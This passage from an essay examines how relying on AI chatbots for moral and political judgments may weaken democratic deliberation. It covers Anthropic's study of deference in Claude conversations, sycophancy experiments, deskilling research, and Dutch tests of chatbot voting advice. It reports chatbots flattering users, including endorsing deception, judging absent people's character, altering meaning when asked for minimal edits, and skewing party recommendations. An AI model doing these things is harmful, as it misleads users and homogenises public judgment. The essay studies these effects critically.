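The researchers chose the questions in these experiments. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead analysed what people brought to Claude themselves, using 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic.

One danger the researchers looked for was value judgment distortion, in which a person makes value judgments that do not reflect their own values. Because a transcript seldom shows what those values are, the researchers measured the potential for distortion, which they took to arise when a user hands moral judgments over to the AI. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one graded the rest. More than 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's grade, a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale. The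 frequencies below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Level | What the user does | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values but keeps the final say | about 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | Regularly relies on the AI for value judgments, as in "tell me if I'm a good person" | about 1 in 210 |
| Severe | Systematically hands over moral judgment, as in "I only trust your ethical guidance" | about 1 in 2,100 |

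At that rate, 100 million chatbot conversations a day would include nearly 48,000 severe cases. Sharma and colleagues also looked for two other dangers, false beliefs and actions that go against the user's values. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed a moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three dangers, compared with about 5% of those on society and culture and less than 1% of those on software development.

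In the moderate and severe cases of value judgment distortion, users nearly always asked Claude for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and seldom disputed the answer. Claude most often responded by judging someone's character, for instance by calling a partner toxic or manipulative.

Sharma and colleagues have a different idea of harm from Thayer's. They say deference is a problem only if it leads people away from the truth or from their own values. Suppose a woman asked Claude for every moral verdict and always received one that matched her values. Sharma and colleagues would flag her conversations as risky but would not say she had come to harm. Hills would reply that she still did not understand why the verdicts were right, and Thayer would add that she was losing the habit of judging.

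In the main sample, the researchers found no user whose value judgments had clearly shifted away from their own values. But they could detect a shift only if the user recognised it in the same conversation, for example by expressing regret. A user who absorbs someone else's values may never notice, or may notice later and not tell the chatbot.

Users seem to like handing over their judgment, at least at the time. In a different set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for value judgment distortion received a thumbs up more often than average. Conversations in which the distortion appeared to have happened were rated well below average, partly because the researchers used regret as one of the signs to identify them. The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025,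 but the researchers can't say whether people were behaving differently or different people were leaving ratings.

### When the AI agrees with the user

Judges tell the losing side that it is wrong, whereas a chatbot may tell whoever is asking that they are right. Someone who accepts such an answer has not deferred in the usual sense, because they already held the opinion.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared 11 AI models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in all. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. People who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced they were in the right and less willing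 to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

Thayer feared that people would stop forming opinions. Users whom an AI flatters keep their opinions and hold them more firmly, but they lose a chance to find out they are mistaken. Flattery therefore threatens the correction of errors more than the habit of judging. Newer models may do less of this harm, since Anthropic has roughly halved sycophancy in Claude's relationship advice.

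Flattery cannot explain the shifts that Landes and Teng measured, because the advice with the clearest effects went against what people already thought. In Landes's third experiment, participants started well on the generous side of the scale, and the chatbot recommended the selfish option. Teng's chatbot was set up to argue against nearly every rating it was trying to change. Ordinary chatbots probably disagree with their users less often, so they may change fewer minds than these experiments suggest and leave more people surer of what they already believed.

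Flattery and deference can also occur together. A woman who suspects that her partner is manipulative might ask Claude whether he is, hear that he is, and leave him because Claude said so. Claude's answer gave her the confidence to act on her suspicion, but Claude had heard only her side, and a court would have heard from the partner too. Anthropic expects that making Claude less sycophantic will help but will not be enough, because users also treat it as an authority and accept its answers without question.

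Since users rate such conversations highly, a company that trained its chatbot on those ratings might encourage more of them. Sharma and colleagues looked for this effect in a preference model, a program that scores a chatbot's possible replies during training. They repeatedly picked the model's highest-scoring replies to 360 artificial prompts. This did not make replies that took over the user's judgment much more or less common.

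### Private dilemmas and public questions

Thayer was concerned with laws and elections, but most of this evidence comes from private life. Landes and colleagues asked about laptops and used cars, and Cheng and colleagues asked about personal quarrels. Teng's participants judged other people's misconduct, which is closer to what a citizen does, but they did not judge any law or policy.

One group of severe cases in the Claude conversations included verdicts on public figures and institutions, along with disputes about neighbours, colleagues and relatives. Sharma and colleagues don't count the public cases separately, but they found that users most often wanted a judgment on somebody in their own lives.

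Landes and colleagues cite experiments on political questions in which language models told to argue a case increased support for bans on smoking and assault weapons. But they say earlier research on AI persuasion had not examined whether people were weighing the reasons or deferring to the AI. None of the studies in this group compared a ballot measure recommendation that included reasons with one without reasons, so the part of Thayer's warning about unreasoned acceptance remains untested on the questions he cared about.

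People might defer less on questions like abortion or guns, because many voters already have firm views on them and would notice at once if a chatbot recommended the other side. On an obscure ballot measure, they may have no view to weigh against the advice.

Voters who rely on a chatbot are also less likely to discover a mistake than people who rely on one for a private decision. A man who promised his laptop to his uncle, but sells it to a stranger on a chatbot's advice, will have to face his uncle and may learn from the conversation that he should have kept his promise. A voter who takes a chatbot's word on assisted dying may never meet a patient the law affects.

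## Losing the practice of deciding and correcting

Thayer's greatest fear was that people who leave hard questions to judges will become less able to answer them. This fear assumes that political judgment is a skill people develop through practice and lose without it. If he was right, accepting one verdict from a court or a chatbot does little harm, but accepting verdicts for years could leave people unable to decide for themselves.

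### Mill's good despot

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that even rule by a good despot would be a disaster, because the despot would be managing the affairs of "a mentally passive people". He was answering a common saying of his day, that despotism would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. Mill granted for the sake of argument that such a ruler would make good laws, appoint honest officials and keep taxes light.

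Mill argued that few people think hard about a question for its own sake. Most need "the prospect of some practical use" for their conclusions, and under a despot, however kind, a subject's opinion about public affairs changes nothing. Subjects would stay shrewd about their own work and families, but most would understand government only as people understand a craft whose tools they have never handled. They would also stop caring about their country, because "the food of feeling is action" and they would have nothing to do for it. Mill thought that in a civilised country a good despot did more damage than a bad one, because a bad one leaves people angry enough to rebel. He wrote that the mild rule of Augustus prepared the Romans for Tiberius.

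Mill's remedy was to give ordinary people public work. He believed that a shopkeeper who served on a jury or in a parish office learned to "weigh interests not his own" and to judge by the common good.

Judges who strike down some laws are far from being despots, and voters' opinions still count for a great deal. Mill considered a closer case, in which a despot holds his power in reserve and lets people run most things as if they governed themselves. He thought this would remove much of the harm, though people could never forget that they held their freedom "on sufferance". His argument therefore implies that judicial review causes some loss, but much less than despotism does, and it gives no way to estimate how much. His evidence is also poor. He contrasts the energetic English and Americans with envious "Orientals" and submissive Frenchmen, and attributes much of the difference to their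 governments.

### How the loss could feed itself

If voters lost their skill at deciding and correcting, the cycle of distrust that Thayer described in 1901 would grow stronger. Suspicion of democracy would become what Moyn and Stern call "a self-fulfilling prophecy", because people who already distrusted voters would have better evidence for their view and could ask for stronger courts.

A loop of this kind can level off. Suppose, with invented figures, that each extra point of reliance on courts lowers the public's political skill by half a point, and that each point of lost skill adds half a point of reliance. If reliance rises by 10 points, skill falls by 5, which adds 2.5 points of reliance, which lowers skill by another 1.25 points. The additions keep shrinking, and reliance settles about 13.3 points above where it started. If both effects were a full point, every round would be as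 large as the one before, and reliance would rise until people left everything to the courts. Thayer wrote as though the stronger loop were at work, but he had no measure of either effect.

People had other reasons to lose faith in voters. Moyn and Stern write that by the First World War, critics found the educative view of democracy naive. In the 1920s the American journalist Walter Lippmann argued that experience of mass politics had refuted it. Meanwhile, governments were handing more decisions to executives and expert administrators. All this could have increased distrust of voters even if no court had struck down a law.

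AI complicates the loop further because models have been improving within months, while judges do not get noticeably wiser from one year to the next. The gap between AI and citizens can therefore widen even if no citizen loses any skill. People might then rely on AI more because it had become more useful, so rising use alone would not show that their judgment had declined.

### Jurors and poll workers

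Thayer's argument assumes that making public decisions teaches people something. Juries are a good test of this, because courts summon citizens who did not volunteer. In the 1830s Alexis de Tocqueville, the French writer on American democracy, described juries as schools. Thayer was an authority on jury trials but, according to Moyn and Stern, shows no sign of having taken up Tocqueville's argument. He even thought judges should share their own view of the facts with jurors.

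For *Jury Service and Electoral Participation* (2008), Gastil, Deess and colleagues collected the names of 13,237 jurors from court records in eight American counties and matched about two-thirds of them to voting records. They compared jurors who deliberated with jurors who were seated but never had to reach a decision because their trials ended early, for instance in a mistrial.

Criminal jurors who had voted in fewer than half of earlier elections later voted about 4 percentage points more often if they reached a verdict than if their trial ended early. For those on hung juries, which could not agree on at least one charge, the difference was about 7 points. Hung juries had deliberated for nine hours on average, compared with three and a half for juries that reached a verdict, which suggests that deliberating matters more than reaching a verdict. Voting did not change significantly among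 jurors in civil cases or people who already voted regularly.

The researchers had expected the effect to be strongest among infrequent voters on criminal juries, but it appeared in only one of the four groups they analysed. They also accepted a 10% risk of a false positive on each test, which is a lenient standard, and the result for verdicts met only that standard.

In *Deliberative Democracy and the American Civil Jury*, Hans, Gastil and Feller (2014) re-examined the civil jurors and found that people were more likely to vote after serving on a jury that had twelve members or had to be unanimous. This makes sense because earlier research found that juries discuss the evidence more thoroughly when they must agree unanimously. However, looking for effects in smaller groups after finding none overall can produce some results by chance.

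Spain provides a cleaner experiment because it chooses polling station officials by lottery and requires them to serve. Artes and Jurado (2023), in *Compulsory civic duty and turnout*, surveyed 279 people who had served in the April 2019 general election and 1,319 who had not. The officials were about 8% more likely to say that they had voted in the local and European elections a month later, but the difference had disappeared by the next general election, in November. Serving had not changed their attitudes to voting or democracy either. Mill might not have expected the job to teach them much, though, because poll workers check names and count ballots without having to weigh anyone's interests or settle a disagreement.

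All of these studies measured turnout, which is easy to find in records or ask about in a survey, but someone can vote more often without judging any better. Mill's claim was about moral character. In the closest test of that claim, a field experiment with 552,525 Americans aged 18 to 20 encouraged some of them to register and vote. The encouragement raised voting but did not reduce later crime. Young people who vote do commit fewer crimes, but this may be because people who were already more law-abiding were more inclined to vote.

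### Ballot initiatives

Ballot measures give voters practice in the kind of decision Thayer cared about, because voters approve or reject a law themselves. Americans get a lot of this practice. Treisman (2026), in *Where voters stand on state ballot measures, from abortion to LGBTQ rights*, counted 146 statewide measures in the 2026 election cycle. In about half the states, citizens can use the initiative process to put measures on the ballot by collecting signatures. If voting on laws teaches people about politics, people in those states should know more about it than people elsewhere.

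Some early studies found that ballot initiatives make people more knowledgeable about politics. Seabrook, Dyck and Lascher tested this claim in *The ballot initiative process does not make people more generally knowledgeable* (2015), using surveys of more than 120,000 voters in 48 states. They found no benefit, regardless of how often a state used initiatives, how many were on the ballot or how much money the campaigns spent. Their earlier paper, *Do Ballot Initiatives Increase General Political Knowledge?* (2014), suggests that a crowded ballot might make it harder for people to learn about their elected institutions.

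This is a setback for the educative view, although the surveys asked about politics in general. A voter who spends a month arguing about a rent control measure may learn a lot about housing and still not know which party controls the Senate. Thayer's examples, railroad rates and paper money, also involved learning about a particular issue.

The evidence that initiatives raise turnout is better. *Engaged by the Initiative?* argues that initiative campaigns, especially close ones, bring more people to the polls. Between 1978 and 2004, initiatives raised turnout in six of the seven midterm elections examined. They had no effect in presidential elections, when most people who might be persuaded to vote are already voting. Initiatives also did not increase people's confidence that they could influence government. So asking people to decide more laws seems to get some of them to vote, but there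 is little sign that it makes them more capable citizens.

### Abortion after Dobbs

In June 2022 the Supreme Court returned a major moral question to voters and legislators when it overruled *Roe v. Wade* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. *Roe*, decided in 1973, had stopped states from banning abortion before a fetus could survive outside the womb. Thayer would have expected that legislators had grown careless under *Roe* and would have to become more responsible without it.

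Something like that happened in a few states. Thirteen states had already passed bans that would take effect only if *Roe* fell, so legislators could vote for them without anyone having to live under them. Tennessee's ban, passed in 2019, had no outright exception even for saving the woman's life. A doctor who performed an emergency abortion could be prosecuted and would then have to prove it had been necessary. In 2023, months after the ban took effect, the legislature replaced this rule with a narrow exception. Texas lawmakers voted almost unanimously in 2025 to clarify when doctors could perform abortions, after reports that women had died because treatment came too late. These legislators did correct their mistakes, but only after the mistakes had harmed pregnant women.

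Voters also decided abortion questions directly. In August 2022 Kansans rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from their constitution. About 920,000 people voted, nearly twice as many as in the primary four years earlier. National turnout in that November's midterms, though, was about 46% of eligible voters, down from 50% in 2018, when *Roe* was still in force. Supporters of abortion rights won 17 of 21 statewide contests from 2022 to 2026, including all seven in 2022 and 2023 and those in seven of ten states in 2024. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Idaho measure failed — with LDS Church help — but voters deliver abortion-rights wins* (2026) reports that they won in Missouri, Virginia and Nevada in November 2026 and lost in Idaho.

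Missouri comes closest to what Thayer's circle had in mind. Its ban took effect on the day of *Dobbs*, and in 2024 voters narrowly overturned it. Legislators then put a new ban on the ballot. Rosenbaum (2026) reports in *Missourians reject ballot proposal that would have re-imposed an abortion ban* that they combined it with a ban on gender-transition treatment for minors, and that opponents called the measure misleading. Voters rejected it. They had lived under a law, reversed it and then kept the reversal, although the combined measure makes the last vote harder to interpret.

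Polls suggest that most voters had made up their minds about abortion before *Dobbs*, rather than learning from experience after it. Shortly before the decision, Pew Research Center found that 61% of Americans thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases. Two years later, it found that 63% thought so. Many of the ballot results may have expressed opinions that people had held throughout the *Roe* years.

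Those years fit Thayer's warning poorly. Courts controlled abortion law for almost half a century, and Americans argued about abortion the whole time. They marched, founded organisations and chose presidents partly for the judges they would appoint. Judicial review may have directed this energy towards the courts, but it did not make the public apathetic. A follower of Thayer could answer that abortion is exceptional and that judicial review weakens popular responsibility on questions that fewer people feel strongly about.

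The effect of returning abortion to the political process also cannot be separated from everything else that changed after *Dobbs* in 2022. *Roe* stopped applying in every state on the same day, so no state remained under the old rule for comparison. State courts continued to decide abortion cases. In states without the initiative, such as Texas and Tennessee, opponents of a ban could not put the question to the voters themselves. Some legislators also resisted public involvement. In 2023, three months before Ohio voted on abortion rights, its legislature asked voters to make the state constitution harder to amend, and they refused.

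### Moral deskilling

Mill's explanation for why people stop thinking does not apply very well to AI. He thought that a despot's subjects gave up because their conclusions made no difference, but someone who asks a chatbot how to vote still casts the vote and so still has a reason to think. They might lose the practice of thinking, though, because they can now reach a decision without thinking it through.

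The philosopher Shannon Vallor described this danger in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). Deskilling is an older term for workers losing the ability to do a craft by hand after a machine takes it over. Vallor argued that moral skills can be lost the same way. Following Aristotle, she held that good character depends on practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for and act on it. People develop this ability by dealing with many real situations, getting some wrong and adjusting. If a technology removes chances to practice, adults may lose the skill and the young may never acquire it.

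Her examples predate chatbots. Soldiers who hand decisions about killing to autonomous weapons may lose their practised judgment about when to hold fire. People who leave the care of elderly parents to robots may miss the experience that teaches carers patience and empathy. Vallor did not think such losses were inevitable. A robot that did the heavy physical work might leave a tired daughter with more attention for her father, and technology could also help people practise moral skills.

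Boyd's *Offloading Ourselves* (2026), the founding document of a council on AI ethics at the American Enterprise Institute, applies a similar idea to chatbots. A pastor might deliver a good sermon written by an AI, but preparing a sermon also shapes the pastor, who has to think about the congregation and his own experience. A pastor who stops preparing may become worse at the vocation. Boyd compares AI to an electric bicycle, which can take a rider further or let him coast. Both writers offer reasons to expect deskilling but no measurements of it.

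### What happens to other skills

Researchers have measured how using AI affects more ordinary skills. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues divided nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school into three groups for four maths sessions. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another with a standard chatbot based on GPT-4, and the third with a tutoring version that gave hints but withheld the answers. All then took a test without help. During practice, the standard chatbot raised scores by 48% and the tutoring version by 127%. On the test, students who had used the standard chatbot scored 17% lower than the textbook group, while the tutoring group did about as well as the textbook group. The students who had used the standard chatbot did not realise they had learned less.

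The same can happen to adults. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with a software library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant. The AI group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who had it write the code, but these subgroups were very small and the programmers chose for themselves how to use it.

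In both studies people failed to gain a skill. Thayer and Vallor also feared that people would lose skills they already had, and the best-known evidence for that comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. The researchers looked only at examinations the doctors did without AI. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% in the three months after. This was not a randomised trial, and differences between the patients or a heavier workload could account for some of the drop. If AI did cause it, experts who had done thousands of examinations became noticeably worse within a few months.

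Other trials found that AI helped people learn:

- Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, had 194 Harvard physics students learn one topic in class and another at home with a specially designed AI tutor. They learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time.
- Martín De Simone and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, tested a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria in which teachers guided students' use of a chatbot. Scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, a large gain for a school programme. But the comparison group had no after-school lessons at all, so some of the gain may have come from the extra teaching.
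- Benjamin Lira and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Not Cheating*, had people practise writing cover letters with or without AI. A day later, writing alone, those who had used AI had improved more, even though they had put in less effort.

The maths and physics results suggest that AI helps learners when it makes them do the thinking and harms them when it does the thinking for them. The cover-letter results are an exception, because in a follow-up experiment people who only read a letter written by AI improved as much as those who had used the tool. So a finished answer can teach if the reader treats it as an example. A voter might learn in the same way from a well-argued answer about assisted dying.

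None of these studies measured moral or civic judgment, and their results may not carry over to it. A maths student finds out whether an answer is right, and a doctor gets a laboratory report, but a voter who supported an assisted-dying law may wait years to see its effects and then disagree with neighbours about whether they were good. If people improve mainly through clear feedback, practice at political decisions may teach them little, and they would then lose less by giving it up. Mill and Thayer would probably reply that citizens get feedback from other citizens, who object to bad arguments long before a law's effects are known.

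Deskilling also depends on how much practice AI replaces. The Polish doctors had AI for a routine part of their work. By contrast, few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled were about ethics, and even someone who asks a chatbot about every serious dilemma will still make dozens of small moral decisions a day unaided. People get much less practice at political decisions, and many make a considered decision about a law only when a measure appears on their ballot, perhaps once every two years. A chatbot that fills in the ballot for them could replace nearly all of that practice, so political judgment may be more vulnerable to deskilling than private moral judgment.

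### A trial of moral and civic judgment

A direct test of Thayer's claim would have to last for months and end with people deciding something on their own. Researchers could recruit adults who already use chatbots and randomly assign them to one of three versions of the same assistant. Every week for six months, participants would receive a real local question, such as whether the town should allow a homeless shelter near a school. The first version would recommend an answer and give reasons. The second would ask questions and present the considerations on each side without recommending an answer. The third would supply only facts and leave the moral question to the user.

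Everyone would then lose access to the assistant. Groups of twelve people who had used the same version would discuss a new question and try to reach a unanimous decision. Judges who did not know which version a group had used would score the transcripts. They would look at whether members noticed who would be affected, answered objections and changed their minds for reasons they could state, regardless of which side the group chose. Each person would also take a test, both before the trial and after it, of the abilities that Hills lists, such as giving the reason for a conclusion and applying it to a similar case. Comparing the two results would show whether people had lost skill or only failed to gain any.

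Thayer cared as much about correcting decisions as about making them. So a week later, the researchers could give each group evidence that its decision had harmed people it had overlooked, and see whether the group noticed and corrected the mistake without prompting.

Such a trial would be large but possible. Researchers would need about 390 people for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two versions, if everyone worked alone. But people who deliberate together affect one another's scores. If a tenth of the variation in scores came from differences between groups, researchers would need about 820 people for each version, or nearly 2,500 in all, before allowing for dropouts. Some participants would also consult other chatbots, so the researchers would have to record what people actually used.

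Researchers should test all participants again six months after the assistant is removed. Spain's poll workers returned to normal within seven months of their day of service. If participants who relied on recommendations recover as quickly, they probably just fell out of the habit of thinking such questions through. If they are still worse at deciding and correcting after half a year without the assistant, they will have suffered the kind of loss Thayer described.

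## When many people take their terms and answers from one source

A public can be worse off even if each of its members judges better than before. Suppose a chatbot slightly improves every user's thinking about assisted dying, but leads them all to describe the question the same way and make the same mistake. Public debate then contains fewer ideas, and fewer people can notice the mistake. Thayer saw some of this narrowing in American legislatures, where lawmakers had begun to ask only whether a bill was legal. French lawmakers have rewritten bills to suit the judges.

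### How French legislators wrote for the Constitutional Council

France's 1958 constitution created a Constitutional Council of nine members, each serving a single nine-year term. Tushnet describes the Council as an openly political body whose founders wanted it mainly to keep Parliament from encroaching on the President's powers. Since 1974, any sixty members of either house have been able to ask it to review a bill that Parliament has passed but the President has not yet signed. Even a government with a secure majority has to expect the opposition to challenge its most important bills.

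In January 1982 the Council struck down the compensation terms in a Socialist bill to nationalise banks and large industrial companies. The government rewrote the bill with more generous terms, and the Council accepted it. Alec Stone, whose study Tushnet uses, thought that legislators also made concessions in advance, partly because the Council had "pedagogical authority", meaning that it taught them what to regard as constitutional.

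Such rewriting is not policy distortion if the constitution really did forbid the original measure. If the French constitution required fuller compensation in 1982, the government was obeying it. Tushnet argues that distortion is possible only if legislators are entitled to a view of the constitution that differs from the judges'. Thayer's clear-mistake rule assumes that they are. Someone who thinks the constitution means whatever the judges say will think the politicians are just learning what the law requires.

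A chatbot cannot strike down a bill, so nobody has to adopt its terms to save one. Only something like the Council's pedagogical authority could apply to AI. People may adopt a chatbot's way of describing a question because it is the first they see or because it sounds fair.

### The argument about moral vocabulary

A chatbot might describe the debate over assisted dying as a conflict between personal autonomy and the protection of vulnerable people. That description is reasonable, but a Catholic might start from the sanctity of life, a nurse from mercy, and an old man from what he owes his children. If millions of people read the chatbot's description first, these other starting points may gradually disappear from public argument.

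In *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, Monti (2026) argues that this would affect how people understand themselves as well as how they debate. He draws on the philosophers Jürgen Habermas and Charles Taylor, who hold that people work out what they want by using words they share with others. Someone might ask herself whether her wish to avoid a quarrel is prudent or cowardly. A friend can dispute her choice of word, and both may come away with a better idea of what cowardice is. Monti thinks this mutual correction is missing with a chatbot, which can supply moral words to a vast audience but has no life of its own in which to test them and cannot question its developers' rules.

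Monti calls the danger "linguistic value capture". The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses "value capture" for cases where a person with rich or half-formed values enters a setting that offers a simpler version of them, and the simpler version takes over. A student who wanted to understand history, for example, may end up caring only about grades. Monti expects chatbots to do this more subtly, because they can adapt their language to each user and do not have to simplify so crudely. A company or government that controlled the chatbots would then have power over the language citizens use to deliberate. Monti counts this as domination, because the public would have no say in how that power was used.

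Monti gives no evidence that anyone's moral vocabulary has narrowed. Some of the research he cites finds that the values language models express vary a good deal with the language and context of the question. He infers from this that developers can easily steer the models. But the variation also counts against narrowing, because a chatbot whose moral language changed from one conversation to the next would not spread any single vocabulary.

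Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues argue in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that if many people rely on a few similarly trained models, they may agree because the models tend to frame things alike, and not because they have seen the same evidence. They point to research on the news media, which seldom change people's opinions directly but do influence which issues people think about and how they describe them. They do not expect AI to convert whole populations to one ideology.

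They accept that some standardisation is useful, since people who share a vocabulary can at least understand each other's arguments. They also consider the objection that AI companies will want models with original ideas because scientific research needs such ideas. They reply that this incentive is weak in government communications, legal work and everyday conversation, where people often prefer safe and familiar wording.

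### Whether AI makes opinions more alike

Language models produce less varied text than the human writing they learn from. According to *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), researchers have most consistently blamed this on the later stage of training, in which developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text. But people can ignore or rewrite what a chatbot gives them, so less varied text does not necessarily make their opinions more alike.

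Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to a chatbot. Among heavy users, nearly 70% more essays stayed neutral instead of taking a side. Heavy users also said more often that the essay was not in their own voice. However, participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and people with no strong view may have been the most willing to let it write for them.

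Their second study avoids this problem. They took 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT, and asked three AI models to revise them using comments from a human expert. The students' own revisions had been small and gone in various directions. Even when the researchers asked for only minimal changes, the models' revisions were larger, and a computer analysis of meaning found that they all moved the essays in the same direction. One student had written that America was not ready for self-driving cars because the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks. A model asked to correct the grammar reversed the reason, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion.

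AI can also influence what people write about without supplying the words. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people wrote essays with a tool that suggested how to continue. If the tool suggested text on a topic, the topic was much more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. In an earlier experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite, people who wrote with an opinionated AI moved towards its opinion when they later stated their own.

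The best contrary evidence comes from computer programming. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied 61,565 entries to 285 online programming contests between 2019 and mid-2026 and found no general decline in the variety of methods that contestants used to solve the problems. The wording of the programs did become more alike. Among entries that set an arbitrary number to start a random process, a growing share used 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. That share grew much faster after ChatGPT appeared and reached 91.9% by May 2026.

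Burtch's explanation is that people keep control of the choices they care about and leave the rest to the AI, so only the choices they leave to it become uniform. Contestants cared about their method, because a better one could win, but not about their variable names. He adds that methods could also converge if people came to believe that the AI chose better than they did.

The same distinction applies to political opinions. A woman who opposes a homeless shelter near her child's school and asks a chatbot to improve her letter to the council will sound more like other letter writers, but she keeps her opinion. If she asks whether she should oppose the shelter, she lets the chatbot decide her opinion. The experiments on moral advice suggest that some people would accept its answer without weighing the reasons. Voters also gain nothing from having an unusual reason for voting yes, whereas programming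 contests reward people for being different.

AI can also increase variety. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports an experiment in which an AI taking part in group discussions brought in more arguments.

### One adviser and 1,001 voters

When many people take the same answer from one source, they also share its mistakes, so a majority vote does less to correct them. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is more reliable than any one of them, because their mistakes partly cancel out.

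Suppose 1,001 people vote on a proposal and each has a 55% chance of choosing the better option. On average about 551 will choose it, and the majority will be right about 99.9% of the time. Now suppose 300 of them follow one adviser who is right 80% of the time. The average voter's accuracy rises from 55% to about 62%, but the majority is now right only about 80% of the time. When the adviser is wrong, all 300 followers vote the wrong way, and the other 701 cast about 386 correct votes, far short of the 501 needed for a majority.

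| Voters who follow the adviser | Average voter's accuracy | Chance of a correct majority when the adviser errs | Chance of a correct majority overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | does not apply | 99.9% |
| 50 | 56% | 93% | 98.6% |
| 91 | 57% | 50% | 90% |
| 150 | 59% | 1% | 80% |
| 300 | 62% | almost 0 | 80% |

When the adviser errs, about 91 followers, or one voter in eleven, are enough to give the vote an even chance of going wrong. It would take more if the remaining voters were better judges, about 167 if each were right 60% of the time.

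Each follower chooses sensibly, since following the adviser raises his chance of being right from 55% to 80%. He has no reason to stop unless he cares about the reliability of the whole vote, and even then, judging for himself again would make almost no difference to it.

The example assumes that followers copy the adviser exactly and all get the same answer. If a chatbot instead answered each of the 300 separately, with an independent 80% chance of being right each time, their mistakes would tend to cancel out and the majority would almost never be wrong. Variation between answers, which looks like a defect in an adviser, would protect the vote from shared mistakes.

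Using several advisers also helps, as long as they make different mistakes. If the 300 followers split evenly among three advisers who are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 91% of the time. With ten such advisers the figure is about 99.7%. But if all ten make the same mistakes, they are no better than one, and the figure falls back to 80%.

An adviser would improve the result only if it were more reliable than the group, not just more reliable than each voter. Here, it would have to be right more than 99.9% of the time. The threshold is much lower if voters know little. If each voter is right only 51% of the time, the majority is right about 74% of the time, and this rises to 80% if 300 voters follow the adviser that is right 80% of the time.

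An adviser helps most when voters share a prejudice. If each voter has only a 45% chance of being right, the majority is almost always wrong, but the same 300 followers would make the majority right 80% of the time. The voters of Minersville may have been in this position over the flag salute.

Real voters were never independent, because they read the same newspapers and follow the same parties. If 300 of the 1,001 voters already took their opinions from a newspaper that was right 70% of the time, the majority would be right only about 70% of the time. Replacing the newspaper with a chatbot that was right 80% of the time would be an improvement. A chatbot's effect therefore depends on whether it replaces people's own judgment or a worse common source.

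This calculation, like the earlier ones about hasty officials, assumes that the question has a right answer, which is doubtful for assisted dying. But a voter can still make a mistake by her own standards if she chooses a party or proposal that conflicts with what she cares about. A shared adviser can lead many people with different values to make such mistakes in the same direction. Researchers can test for this without deciding whose values are correct.

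### Chatbots as voting advisers

Dutch voters have long had StemWijzer and Kieskompas, online questionnaires that compare a person's opinions with the parties' positions. In October 2025, eight days before a general election, the Dutch data protection authority published a comparison of these tools with four chatbots. Al Jazeera's *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) names the chatbots as ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and one from the French company Mistral, and says that the authority used fictitious voters in the comparison.

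The authority's own summary, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025), reports that the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and that one chatbot did so in over 80%. According to the University of Amsterdam (2025), several other parties, including the Christian Democrats, hardly ever came first even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly. The authority did not think anyone had biased the chatbots on purpose. The Jakarta Post (2025) quotes it as blaming the way they work.

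About one person in ten in a Dutch survey described by AlgoSoc, a research programme on public values and algorithms, was likely to ask an AI for election advice. Suppose that one voter in ten followed such advice, and that 56% of them voted for the two parties the chatbots favoured, compared with 30% of everyone else. The two parties' combined share would rise from 30% to 32.6%. The increase would be worth about four of the 150 seats in the Dutch parliament, which could decide who forms a government. But D66, a centrist party that the chatbots barely recommended, won the most votes, so the chatbots evidently did not control the result.

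Many voters also rely on StemWijzer and Kieskompas, so a mistake in either could mislead a great many people. But unlike with chatbots, anyone can read their questions and see which positions they attribute to each party, so a party can complain before the election. The authority also used these tools as its standard of correctness, so it measured how far the chatbots departed from them, not whether the chatbots were right.

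The same authority tested chatbots again before the municipal elections of March 2026 and warned that they "ignore local parties", in the words of the headline on NL Times' *voting aid* page. Danish researchers who tested leading chatbots in February and March 2026 also found them biased and advised against using them for political advice, according to University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026).

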